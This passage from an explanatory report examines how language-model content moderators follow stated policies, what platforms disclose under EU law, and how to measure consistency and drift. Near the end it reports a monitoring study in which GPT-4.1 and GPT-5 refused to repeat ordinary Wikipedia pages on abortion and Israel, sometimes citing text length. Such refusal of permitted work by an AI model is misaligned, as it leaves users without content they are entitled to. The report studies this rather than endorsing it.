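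The choice of examples also matters. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that on ModerationBench's random posts, Gemini achieved almost the same F1 with examples typical of each label (0.59) as with the full written policy (0.60), though using examples cost nearly three times as much. When the researchers instead chose the examples most similar to each new post, the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged across ten models rose from 13.6 to 28.7 percent.

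This may be because the safe examples came only from verified organisations. An ordinary user's swearing would look much more like the rude examples than like a government announcement. Mazzoni and Failla used similar posts from ModerationBench itself as examples, whether safe or unsafe, and Jev's accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.7 percent. The models and inputs were different, so this doesn't confirm the explanation. But a site that uses precedents would be wise to include posts it decided to keep, especially ones that look like violations.

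### Reclaimed slurs

A slur can be an attack when an outsider uses it and a sign of affection between members of the group it targets. Chance and Chang used this difference to test whether moderators follow their own stated policies. They gave 300 posts to four general models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective. Each post contained one of three slurs and had been labelled by at least five people from the relevant community.

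The systems agreed poorly with the majority of annotators, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was worst for the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where almost every system agreed with the annotators less than chance would predict. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59 percent of the posts using that slur. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and only when given definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

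Llama Guard 3's hate category prohibits content that demeans people. Reclaimed use generally doesn't demean people, but the model put reclaimed and derogatory posts in largely the same categories. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Chance and Chang caution that such results don't show that the systems fail at what their developers designed them to do.

Part of the problem may be that the annotators had to assume the author belonged to the group, while the basic prompt didn't tell the models to. The longer prompt did, but it also gave the definitions, so any improvement could have come from either change. A moderator that doesn't know who wrote a post has to guess whether the author belongs to the group, even if it follows the policy perfectly.

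Most of the changes the longer prompt made to Gemma 2's verdicts were corrections, but for Llama 3 and WildChat most were new mistakes. The models also began repeating the definitions' wording in their explanations, whichever verdict they gave, so a site that checked only the explanations could easily believe that its new definition had worked.

The researchers added a sentence to the hate speech policy for Google's ShieldGemma saying that reclaimed use is not a violation. The model's F1 at identifying reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. But the estimated probability of a violation fell for derogatory posts as well, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The sentence may have had some of the intended effect, since the estimate fell more for reclaimed posts. It also made the model more lenient in general, and raising the threshold could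 have done that without changing the policy.

The models in this audit are old, and 300 posts are too few for precise comparisons. Newer models may recognise more reclaimed language from its wording, but they will still need information about the author when the wording is ambiguous.

### Taking the rule away

A more direct test of whether a model uses its policy is to remove the rule that a post breaks. If no other rule covers the post, the correct verdict changes to safe, and a model that still calls it unsafe is following its default. *LPG* (2026) reports that in this test, Qwen3-4B and DynaGuard-8B changed their verdicts to safe at low and inconsistent rates, so they often kept enforcing the removed rule.

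*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) runs a similar test on models that read images and text, using pairs of cases in which different context can change the correct outcome. A model that ignores the context can do fairly well on individual cases but can't get both cases in a pair right when the correct outcomes differ. Several models scored above 60 on individual cases, but the best got both right in only 35.4 percent of pairs. Models were better at identifying the relevant rules, with a top score of 69.3. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests the same images under different rules, also found that models often recognise risky content but don't reliably follow the changed policy.

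Models can be too sensitive to policy changes that should make no difference. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, reversed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts, depending on the model. Most of the reversals were from safe to unsafe.

Stability doesn't prove that a model follows its policy either. LPG's developers built their own guard model, which returns a verdict and the number of any rule the content breaks. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audited it on 200 violations. Reordering the rules left 92.5 percent of the model's verdicts unchanged, and adding irrelevant rules changed only 2.7 percent from unsafe to safe. The model also reliably identified the rule that applied, but its verdict barely depended on what that rule said. If the civility site replaced its ban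 on jokes about appearance with a rule allowing them, such a model might still remove the haircut comment and cite the new rule.

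## What must be disclosed before anyone can check the moderator

If the civility site removes the haircut comment and cites its rule on insults, the citation doesn't prove that the moderator followed the rule. To judge whether the removal was correct, an outsider needs the policy, the comment and any context the policy makes relevant. To find out why the moderator decided as it did, the outsider would have to run it again, which takes more information. A moderator that acts on scores works roughly like this:

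remove x if f_m(x, Q, E) ≥ t

Here x is the post with its context, m is the version of the model, Q is the prompt, E is the set of precedents in the prompt, and t is the threshold for action. If the site withholds m, Q, E or t, outsiders can't be sure of reproducing the decision. Even if the site discloses all four, they may not reproduce it, because some models give different answers on different runs.

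### What each disclosure reveals

The civility site could publish seven things that bear on the removal.

| What the site publishes | What an outsider can check | What the outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| User-facing guidelines | Whether a reasonable reading of "do not insult other people" covers the comment | Whether the site counts jokes as insults |
| Internal enforcement rules | Whether the site had decided that jokes about appearance count | Whether the model received that decision |
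| The prompt | Whether the model received it, and in what words | Whether those words affected the verdict |
| The precedents | Whether the site had removed similar jokes before | Whether the earlier removals were correct |
| The threshold | Whether a score of 0.75 was high enough for removal | Why the comment scored 0.75 |
| The model and its version | Whether the same model, given the same inputs, returns the same verdict | What the model learned in training |
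| The reason for the removal | Whether the rule it cites exists and could apply | Whether that rule actually led to the verdict |

Even a well-run site's guidelines and prompt are worth comparing. If the internal rules count jokes as insults but the engineer who wrote the prompt left that rule out, the haircut comment may stay up. Someone who has only the guidelines would probably conclude that the site tolerates jokes. They could find the omission if they also had the internal rules and the prompt.

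Each text also needs a date or version number. If the site removes the comment on Monday and exempts jokes on Tuesday, anyone who checks Monday's removal against Tuesday's prompt will mistake a correct decision for an error.

The other disclosures are of little use without the posts themselves. The EU's database of moderation decisions leaves them out, and removed comments are usually no longer visible on the site.

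### Published rules and applied rules

Bluesky discloses more than most platforms. It provides public streams of its posts and of the labels its moderators apply, and according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), anyone can retrieve the definition and default action for each label. Outsiders can also count the labels issued by Bluesky's country-specific services. Those services issued 68 labels for Germany, 31 for Turkey and 16 for Brazil, and all but three were instructions to hide a post or an account.

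Bluesky's instructions to its human moderators are not public, so the ModerationBench researchers mostly had to use the rules of its software vendor, Hive, instead. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Hive's software assigns six labels, including those for nudity and self-harm, while people assign the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Hive's rules are therefore a reasonable guide to those six labels, but a poor guide to how Bluesky's staff would judge, for example, a joke about a haircut.

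The missing instructions also make Bluesky's mistakes hard to identify. When the researchers disagreed with one of its labels, Bluesky may have made an error or followed an instruction they never saw.

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to recover unwritten moderation criteria on Reddit from past removals. They trained a separate classifier for each of 97 communities, using comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and a similar number that had stayed up. During training, the software split each comment into two pieces, scored each piece, and combined the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment. This taught the classifiers to score short fragments, so the researchers could give every classifier the same list of phrases, one to nine words long, and see where the scores differed.

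In a video game community, the names of some games and companies scored unusually high. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies, which no one would expect from a general rule on civility or low-quality comments. Place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" also scored high there, apparently because moderators were strict about staying on topic.

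In 16 percent of communities, moderators had removed more than 90 percent of the sampled comments that contained the word "mod", short for moderator. That rate overstates ordinary removals because about half of the sampled comments had been removed, compared with only about 5 percent of comments on Reddit as a whole. A removal rate of 90 percent in the sample corresponds to roughly 32 percent in ordinary use, which is still more than six times the usual rate. When the researchers had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, 16 of 60 classifiers overgeneralised from this pattern and flagged every one. A site that trained its moderator on such removals could end up enforcing an unwritten ban on mentioning moderators.

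Kim and colleagues also tested whether the official rules helped ChatGPT predict removals. Its average F1 was 0.70 when given only the community's name and 0.68 when also given the rules. The rules did help in some communities, such as fantasy football, where F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.48, but a classifier trained on that community's own removals reached 0.82. The researchers conclude that the criteria for more specific rules often can't be inferred from the published text.

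The comparison is imperfect, partly because ChatGPT answered a different question in each case. With only the name, it had to predict whether moderators would delete a comment, but when given the rules, it had to say whether they prohibited the comment. The researchers also seem to have collected the rules years after the removals. Some criteria that look hidden may be published rules that depend on context missing from the data. For example, phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal in the fantasy football community, which has a rule against separate threads about a member's own team. The data didn't show which thread a comment came from, so the researchers couldn't check whether it broke that rule.

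Despite these weaknesses, the study gives the civility site a good reason to publish a sample of its decisions along with its rules. If its moderators remove newcomers' haircut jokes but leave up regular members' jokes, readers can't tell from the rules alone.

### What Articles 14 and 15 require

Article 14 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires services to include in their terms and conditions information on any restrictions they impose on what users post. This must cover the "policies, procedures, measures and tools" they use for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The terms must be clearly written and publicly available. Small companies must comply too.

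The article doesn't mention prompts or model versions. On a narrow reading, the civility site could comply by publishing its rule and saying that a language model helps enforce it. But the duty to give information on "any restrictions" arguably requires more. If the site prompts the model to count jokes about appearance as insults, and the published rule could reasonably mean the opposite, the prompt contains a restriction that the terms leave out. On that reading, the site must publish the substance of the instruction but not its exact wording.

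Article 14 is weaker on model versions. It requires services to tell users about significant changes to their terms, but replacing a model can change verdicts while the terms stay the same. The European Commission's tool for tracking changes to terms has the same limit. According to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the tool holds more than 790 sets of terms from over 400 services, checks them several times a day and highlights anything new. It could detect an amendment to the civility rule within hours but would miss a new prompt or model.

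Article 15 requires a report on moderation at least once a year. In the Council of the EU's text of the law, a service that uses automated tools must describe them, state their precise purposes, give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate, and list any safeguards. Small and very small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform, so the civility site probably wouldn't have to report. The largest platforms report every six months and break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. Inside Global Tech reports that the Commission's template collects the descriptions as free text, so a platform could name its model and version there, but Article 15 doesn't specifically require this.

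An error rate reported without model versions can hide a bad update. Suppose a moderator gets 2 percent of its decisions wrong for five months, then 14 percent in the sixth month, after the site changes the model. If it makes the same number of decisions each month, the half-yearly report will give an error rate of 4 percent. A user who lost a post in the sixth month could not tell from the report that the moderator was by then making seven times as many errors.

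Article 27 of the DSA covers recommender systems, which determine what users see and in what order. It requires platforms to publish the main parameters of these systems and the reasons for the parameters' relative importance. Articles 14 and 15 don't require that much detail about a moderator.

Under Article 40, regulators can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems, which is more than the public gets. A company would struggle to explain an LLM moderator's logic without disclosing its prompt, or its testing without saying which version it tested. So the EU's rules probably cover prompts and versions at the largest platforms, but only when a regulator asks, and the answer need not become public.

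Platforms also leave out details that the existing system lets them report. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) reports that platforms rarely fill in the database field for a link to the rule behind a decision. Linking to a dated copy of the civility rule would take little effort and would show the user which text the site had applied.

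In the United States, a disclosure law also has to survive a free speech challenge. The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* required platforms to give reasons to users whose posts they removed. The Supreme Court sent the case back and told the lower courts to consider whether the required explanations would unduly burden the platforms' expression. A law that made platforms publish their prompts would probably face the same test. In the EU, the DSA already requires platforms to explain removals.

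### Would publication help people evade the rules?

The case for secrecy is strongest when the moderator is easy to copy. Suppose the civility site uses a downloadable model, publishes its prompt and precedents, and removes anything that scores 0.7 or more. Someone whose haircut joke scores 0.75 can run the same model at home and try different spellings until the score drops to 0.69. The revised comment is just as insulting, and the site never sees the failed attempts. A spammer could automate this to produce thousands of messages that pass.

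Secrecy makes a moderator harder to evade, but not impossible. People can learn what it removes by posting and seeing what disappears. They risk losing their accounts, but a determined spammer can open many. Still, making evasion even modestly harder may matter to a small site.

Secret rules are also hard to follow for people who want to comply. If the site removes the haircut comment and says only that it was uncivil, its author can't tell whether the problem was the sarcasm, the subject or the fact that the target was a stranger. They may make a similar joke the next day and lose their account. Appealing would also be hard, since they would have to argue against a rule they haven't seen.

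The objection also fails to distinguish between two kinds of evasion. A user who learns that the rule covers remarks about appearance might mock the stranger's taste in music instead. That exploits a gap in the rule, and the site can decide whether to close it. A user who writes "b4rber" to confuse the model exploits a weakness in the moderator. Knowing the threshold and the model's version would help that user much more than knowing the definition of an insult. So the site has a fair case for keeping the threshold private, but a weak one for hiding a definition that determines whether a post breaks the rule.

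How much disclosure helps people evade a moderator also depends on the type of moderator. If a filter's list of banned words is published, people can see exactly which letters to change. Publishing a rule against mocking someone's appearance helps them less, provided that the model can recognise mockery in unfamiliar words.

Platforms have a general duty to disclose under EU law, but the exceptions make some allowance for the risk that disclosure will help people evade moderation. Platforms don't have to send a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, which covers much of what people call spam. Very large platforms can also remove information from their published audits and risk assessments if it would create significant security vulnerabilities, but they must give regulators the complete versions and explain why they removed it.

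Outsiders have reason to want to check the moderator. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* notes that platforms have frequently refused to give details of their automated moderation or have made misleading statements about it. A platform might keep its prompt secret to frustrate spammers or to avoid embarrassment, and the public can't tell which.

### Access for auditors, delays and test cases

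An auditor can examine a prompt and threshold without revealing them to spammers. Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar argue that the law should require audits of AI moderation, based on independence, access, publicity and resources. The DSA already requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms, but small sites don't have to commission them. An audit could establish that the civility site's prompt matches its published rule, but it wouldn't give a user anything to quote when appealing a decision about a particular joke.

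Researchers can also use Article 40 to request internal data from very large platforms if they meet conditions such as independence from commercial interests. The data must be for studying systemic risks, meaning broad harms such as the spread of illegal content. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Applicants must say which data they want, which may be difficult, as Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* points out. Platforms publish catalogues of their data to help, but these need not be complete and don't limit what researchers may request, according to a passage of the rules that Europalov reproduces. A researcher could therefore ask for a prompt that no catalogue lists. The platform can object on security grounds, but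 it must then propose another way to provide the data or a suitable substitute.

Tessa and colleagues would use this access to check the database against the platforms' own records. Software would collect the posts a platform had moderated, classify the violations, reconstruct the statements of reasons and compare them with the ones the platform filed. This could expose missing or false entries. But the software would need the version of the platform's policy that applied at the time. If it used a different definition of hate speech, it would flag statements as false when only the definitions differed.

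Delayed publication suits prompts that change often. The civility site could release each prompt some time after replacing it, when knowing its weaknesses would be less useful to a spammer. The delay shouldn't be too long, because the DSA gives users of most online platforms at least six months to complain about a decision. If the site replaced its prompt soon after removing the joke and published the old one three months later, the joke's author would still have nearly three months to use it in a complaint. To prove that nobody had altered the prompt before publication, the site could publish a cryptographic hash of it on the day it took effect. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one comma produces a different code.

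A site can explain a rule without revealing the threshold by publishing test cases. The civility site might publish 50 invented comments, each with the verdict its policy requires and the verdict its moderator gave. It could list the haircut joke beside "Nice haircut" and a harsh criticism of somebody's argument, so that readers could see which of the three it allows. Invented comments also don't expose real users, as published precedents can. However, the site could adjust its prompt until the moderator passed all 50, and the moderator could still do badly on other comments, so an auditor would also need cases that the site had never seen.

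These options work best together. The site can publish every instruction that changes what its rule forbids, and list the policy, prompt and model versions with each removal. It can give the threshold and the full current prompt only to auditors. The author of the joke can then know the rule without spammers learning what score they need to avoid removal.

### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked for in July 2026

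The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has changed its position as automation has spread. In 2020 it wanted the automated moderation that platforms adopted during the pandemic to be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. By 2026, EFF was describing automation as a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, set out eight recommendations on its behalf, six of them for companies:

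- Use automation to help human moderators, not to replace them.
- Be transparent about when and how automation contributes to decisions.
- Audit automated systems regularly for bias, especially in less widely supported languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones.
- Let users appeal and supply context, and have human moderators decide the appeals.
- Assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results.
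- Audit outside vendors against the same principles.

The other two ask lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation, and not to dictate platforms' technical and design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular expression.

The list doesn't mention prompts, thresholds or model versions. Transparency about "how" a company uses automation could cover all three, but a company could also claim to comply by publishing a paragraph saying that AI helps its reviewers. On appeals, EFF asks for more than EU law does. The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids leaving them to automation alone, whereas EFF wants people to make the decisions.

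Its emphasis on language matters because published rules don't show how accurately they are enforced in each language. EFF recalls that leaked Meta documents showed the company's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. Meta's policy may have been reasonable, but nobody could have learned that error rate from reading it. The DSA's breakdown of accuracy by language wouldn't necessarily include it either, because Arabic is not an official EU language.

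### Who publishes moderation prompts

Publishing a prompt need not be technically difficult. Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* calls policy-as-prompt the simplest way to use LLMs for moderation. A site using this method gives the model its written policy as the prompt, and could post the same document on its rules page. But no large platform appears to publish the prompts it uses in production.

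The public dataset *ModerationPrompts* shows what such a prompt might contain. It has several versions based on Bluesky's guidelines and one based on Meta's standards. Each gives the model its task, the policy, the post and a required format for the answer. Some of the Bluesky versions include the full community guidelines, others add detailed rules for each label, and one has labelled examples. A platform that wants to publish its own prompt could use these as templates, but they aren't the instructions that Bluesky or Meta uses.

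Bitsocial, a small social network, comes closer to full disclosure with *ai-moderation-challenge* (2026), open-source software that sends comments to a language model for moderation. Anyone can inspect how it works, but it accepts any model with a compatible connection, so the code alone doesn't identify the model behind a particular decision. If a site says it uses one of OpenAI's ready-made teen safety policies without changes, its users can read the same policy text that the model receives.

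To check how the system had read a rule, ordinary Reddit members would need access to some of the Rules Hub logs that moderators see.

GitHub's *Engaging with the developer community on our approach to content moderation* says the company involves users in developing its site policies and keeps its transparency data in a repository, the tool software developers use to record every change to their code. A small site like the civility site could keep its rule, its retired prompts and the name of its current model in a repository too. The person who posted the haircut joke could then look up the text that applied on the day of the removal and see whether it had changed since.

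## How to measure consistency with a stated standard

An outsider who can rerun the civility site's moderator still has to decide what to measure. A moderator can judge most posts correctly but treat two identical insults differently, or it can give very consistent verdicts that are unrelated to the policy.

### Four measures

As before, V(P, x) is the correct verdict on post x under policy P. M(x, P) is the verdict the moderator returns.

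Policy fidelity is how often the moderator's verdict matches the one the policy requires. Like treatment is how often the moderator gives the same verdict on two posts that are alike in every respect the policy mentions. Stability is how often a verdict survives a change that shouldn't affect it, such as rewording the policy without changing its meaning. To measure stability over time, the tester keeps the policy the same and compares verdicts from two dates. Sensitivity is how often the moderator gives the correct verdict under both the old and new policies when the new policy reverses the correct answer.

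| Measure | Formula | A moderator that passes | What the same moderator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fidelity | Share of posts where M(x, P) = V(P, x) | It judges 980 of 1,000 comments correctly, and its 20 mistakes are all insults to bald men that it lets through | Like treatment, because it removes the same insults when the target has hair |
| Like treatment | Share of matched pairs where M(x, P) = M(x′, P) | It removes every comment | Fidelity, which is 10 percent if one comment in ten breaks the rule |
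| Stability | Share of posts where M(x, P) = M(x, P′), or where M gives the same verdict on both dates | It applies its default and ignores the policy | Sensitivity, because no amendment changes its verdicts |
| Sensitivity | Share of policy flips where M(x, P) = V(P, x) and M(x, Q) = V(Q, x) | It follows every real amendment | Stability, because it also changes verdicts when the site adds a version number |

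To build matched pairs, a tester can change a detail that the policy doesn't mention, such as the colour of the stranger's hair. Rewording the policy needs more care, because a changed verdict may be correct if careful readers think the new wording changes the rule.

A site can test like treatment and stability on 100,000 comments without labelling any, because neither test requires anyone to know the correct verdict. That also makes the tests weak, since a moderator can score 100 percent on both and be wrong every time.

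### Ninety percent accuracy and no flips

Suppose a model judges 100 posts under a strict policy and again under a lenient one. The correct verdict is the same for 80 posts. The other 20 are policy flips, which the strict policy forbids and the lenient policy allows. If the model always applies the strict policy, it gets all 100 verdicts right under that policy and 80 under the lenient one. Its accuracy is 180 out of 200, or 90 percent, but its sensitivity is 0 out of 20 because its verdicts never change with the policy.

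A model that gives the same verdict twice must get one wrong on every flip, because the two correct verdicts differ. Random guessing would get both right on about a quarter of the flips. A model that makes mistakes at random on 10 percent of verdicts would also have 90 percent accuracy, but it would get both verdicts right on about 16 of the 20 flips (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

A model that applies one of the two policies perfectly and ignores the other has an accuracy of 1 − f/2, where f is the share of posts on which the policies disagree (flips). With two flips in 100 posts, it would score 99 percent. A test with few flips therefore can't show whether a model is using the policy it is given, however many posts the test contains.

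### PolicyShiftBench

*PolicyShiftGuard* introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark that uses images instead of comments. Its 2,000 test items are made from 265 images, 262 of which are labeled "pass" under some policies and "block" under others.

The researchers kept the facts about an image separate from the verdict. Three AI models recorded whether each image contained, for example, a clear face or an identity card, and the researchers took the majority answer. Software then applied each policy to those facts as a fixed rule. The 28 policies cover seven kinds of risk. On privacy, a policy for social media allows clear faces and blocks identity cards, while one for street maps blocks both. A policy for a bank's identity check blocks every image that doesn't show an identity card or bank card, so it rejects a selfie that the social media policy would accept.

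To calculate the Policy Shift Score, the researchers group the items that share an image and a kind of risk. Within each group they form every possible pair in which one policy allows the image and the other blocks it. A pair counts only if the model gets both verdicts right:

group score = pairs with both verdicts right ÷ all pairs in the group

The Policy Shift Score is the average of the group scores, which keeps an image with many policies from dominating the result. Suppose two policies block an image and three allow it, which makes six pairs of one blocking and one allowing policy. A model that gets both blocks right but only one of the three allows has three of five verdicts correct, an accuracy of 60 percent, and two of six pairs correct, a group score of 33 percent.

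| Model | F1 (%) | Policy Shift Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The guard model GuardReasoner scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on F1 but does very poorly on Policy Shift Score. Another small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, resembles the always-strict moderator in the worked example. On half of the benchmark, it had an accuracy of 50.0 percent, an F1 of 65.9 and a Policy Shift Score of 2.0. A model that blocked nearly everything would get about the same scores if half the correct verdicts were "block". The general models in the table are no longer the newest, and their successors may well do better.

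PolicyShiftGuard-7B is the researchers' own model. Like CoPE's developers, they trained it on the same content with opposite labels, but they also added a penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here s_block is the model's score for "block" under the policy that forbids the image, and s_allow is its score for "block" under the policy that permits it. The penalty disappears only when the gap between them reaches the margin m. Without this penalty, the same extra training lowered the model's F1 from 72.9 to 59.2.

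On the half of the benchmark that uses policies the model never saw in training, its F1 fell from 86.8 to 67.0, but its Policy Shift Score fell only from 73.8 to 70.4. People who judged the images without seeing the labels were right about 89 percent of the time. The researchers don't report a Policy Shift Score for these people, but it would be about 79 if their mistakes were independent, so the model's score may not be much lower.

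The score measures only whether a model blocks an image, so a model that blocks it for the wrong reason still gets credit. The policies also cover very different settings, such as a bank's identity check and a social network, and a model that can distinguish between those might still miss a one-line exemption for jokes.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes policies that defy common sense. It applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. The loosest classifies none of the images as unsafe, and the strictest, which forbids even a picture of a kiss, classifies 59 percent as unsafe. Guard models trained on one policy did much worse on the others. The civility site could similarly write a policy, for testing only, that bans compliments and allows insults. A moderator that still removed the haircut comment and kept "Nice haircut" would be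 following its default.

### Kappa when violations are rare

Testers often report agreement between a moderator and a human reviewer as Cohen's kappa. Kappa can give odd results when most posts break no rule, as is the case on most sites. In each row below, two judges disagree about 30 of 1,000 posts. The last column gives statistician Kilem Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| Posts each judge flags | Posts both flag | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
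|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 485 | 97% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 15 | 97% | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0 | 97% | −0.02 | 0.97 |

Kappa halves between the first row and the second, although the judges disagree about the same number of posts. If each judge flags 3 percent of posts, they would be expected to agree on 94 percent by chance. That leaves only six percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and 30 disagreements remove half of those. Anyone comparing kappa on a quiet forum with kappa on an abusive one could easily conclude that the quiet forum's moderator was worse, when the difference came from the quiet forum having fewer insults.

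AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that judges guess on only some posts. If π is the average share of posts the two judges flag, the estimated share of guesses is 4π(1 − π), and half of those guesses agree by luck, so chance agreement is 2π(1 − π). When π is 3 percent, chance agreement is 0.058. With observed agreement of 0.97, AC1 is (0.97 − 0.058) ÷ (1 − 0.058), or 0.97.

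This fixes the odd drop but creates a worse problem. In the last row, AC1 is still 0.97 even though the judges never flag the same post, because nearly all of their agreement is on harmless posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports an AC1 of 0.78 between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 on posts that Bluesky had moderated, and higher agreement on its other sets. Those sets contain far more harmless posts, so the higher agreement may be weak evidence of how the models treat violations.

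A tester can avoid the choice by publishing the counts. Dividing the number of posts both judges flag by the number at least one flags gives 0.94 in the first row, 0.33 in the second and 0 in the third.

### Twenty-seven violations in a thousand posts

Rare violations also make recall hard to measure. In ModerationBench's random sample, 2.7 percent of posts broke the policy, which is 27 posts in 1,000. A moderator that catches 18 of the 27 has a recall of 0.67. The standard way to show the uncertainty is a 95 percent interval, and the Wilson formula suits small samples:

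(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 18/27, n = 27 and z = 1.96, the interval for recall runs from about 0.48 to 0.81, so the moderator may be missing anywhere from about a fifth to about half of all violations. The interval is this wide because only 27 of the thousand posts are violations, and the 973 harmless ones don't count toward recall.

Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would require roughly 340 violations, and someone would have to label about 12,600 random posts to find that many at the same rate.

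Sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately saves some of this work. Suppose the civility site has 100,000 comments and its moderator flags 3,000. Reviewers check 300 of the flagged comments and find 200 violations, which suggests that the moderator caught about 2,000. They also check 1,000 of the 97,000 unflagged comments and find five violations, which suggests that it missed about 485. Recall is then 2,000 ÷ 2,485, or 0.80. Because the reviewers found only five missed violations, the Wilson interval for the total missed is wide, from about 200 to 1,100. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.91, even if the estimate of 2,000 is exact. The reviewers should spend most of their remaining time on the unflagged comments to narrow that range.

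Policy flips may be rarer than violations. If an exemption for jokes changes the verdict on one comment in 200, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five flips. A site therefore needs to measure fidelity on random posts and sensitivity on posts written or chosen to test differences between policies.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, tested whether much changes for users when a site replaces its moderator with one of equal accuracy. They trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published reference model and ran them on four public datasets.

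They used two measures:

- Arbitrariness is the share of posts on which at least two of the models disagree. It was 34.2 percent.
- Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that disagree about a post, averaged over all posts. It was 8.3 percent.

Arbitrariness is the more alarming number, but it can only grow as researchers add models, because a post counts as disputed even if only one of the 35 models disagrees. On a typical disputed post, about five models disagreed with the other 30. Pairwise disagreement is more useful to a site because it estimates how many verdicts would change if the site swapped one version for another. At 8.3 percent, the swap would reverse 83 verdicts per 1,000 posts but barely change measured accuracy.

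Models gave conflicting verdicts on 38 percent of statements about race and 20 percent of misogynistic or misandrist ones. They also disagreed on posts that human labellers had judged unanimously, so unclear posts don't account for all the disagreement.

Gomez and colleagues compare such a model to a judge who decides cases by flipping a coin. The comparison is a little unfair, because a deployed classifier normally gives the same post the same verdict every time. Chance affects the verdict only once, before the site launches the model, and the result then applies to everyone. This is more consistent than flipping a coin for each case, but the site still has no defensible reason to give a user whose post it removes. The datasets were also deliberately difficult, and on one of them the reference model was right only 58 percent of the time. A strong LLM would probably show less disagreement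 on ordinary posts, though Palla and colleagues' punctuation test suggests it would still show some.

### Changes over time

A site that rents its model has less control over when such a swap happens. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs the same test on OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models every two weeks. It asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social and political topics, and counts refusals. It also runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation service, which returns flags instead of refusals.

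Between July and September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less. It had not announced some of the other changes:

- In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. GPT-5 and the moderation service showed no such rise.
- In early September, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20 percent. GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent about a week later.

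Texas was passing a law on abortion pills that week, but the researchers can only speculate about a connection. The percentages are also based on few pages. The rise to 20 percent on abortion came from two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers ran some prompts 100 times to see whether the change was real. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page without complaint in the single run of the regular test.

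Refusing to recite an encyclopedia is a different task from judging a user's post, so the study isn't evidence that moderation verdicts drifted. In almost 70 percent of its refusals, GPT-4.1 also gave the length of the text as a reason. OpenAI's moderation service was the closest thing to a moderator in the study, and its results stayed constant between published updates. The method of repeating a fixed test does carry over to moderation.

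The civility site could keep a set of 1,000 comments and run its moderator on them twice in one day, then again a month later. If 12 verdicts differ between the same-day runs and 45 differ after a month, the model or its setup has probably changed. Reviewers should read those 45 comments, because fidelity won't change if the new mistakes and the new corrections cancel out.

Even a small share of changed verdicts can be large compared with the share of violations. In the ModerationBench study, 95 to 96 percent of a model's predictions stayed the same when the researchers gave it more or less of the policy. If 4 percent of verdicts changed in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the 40 changes would outnumber the 27 violations.

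### Posts with more than one defensible verdict

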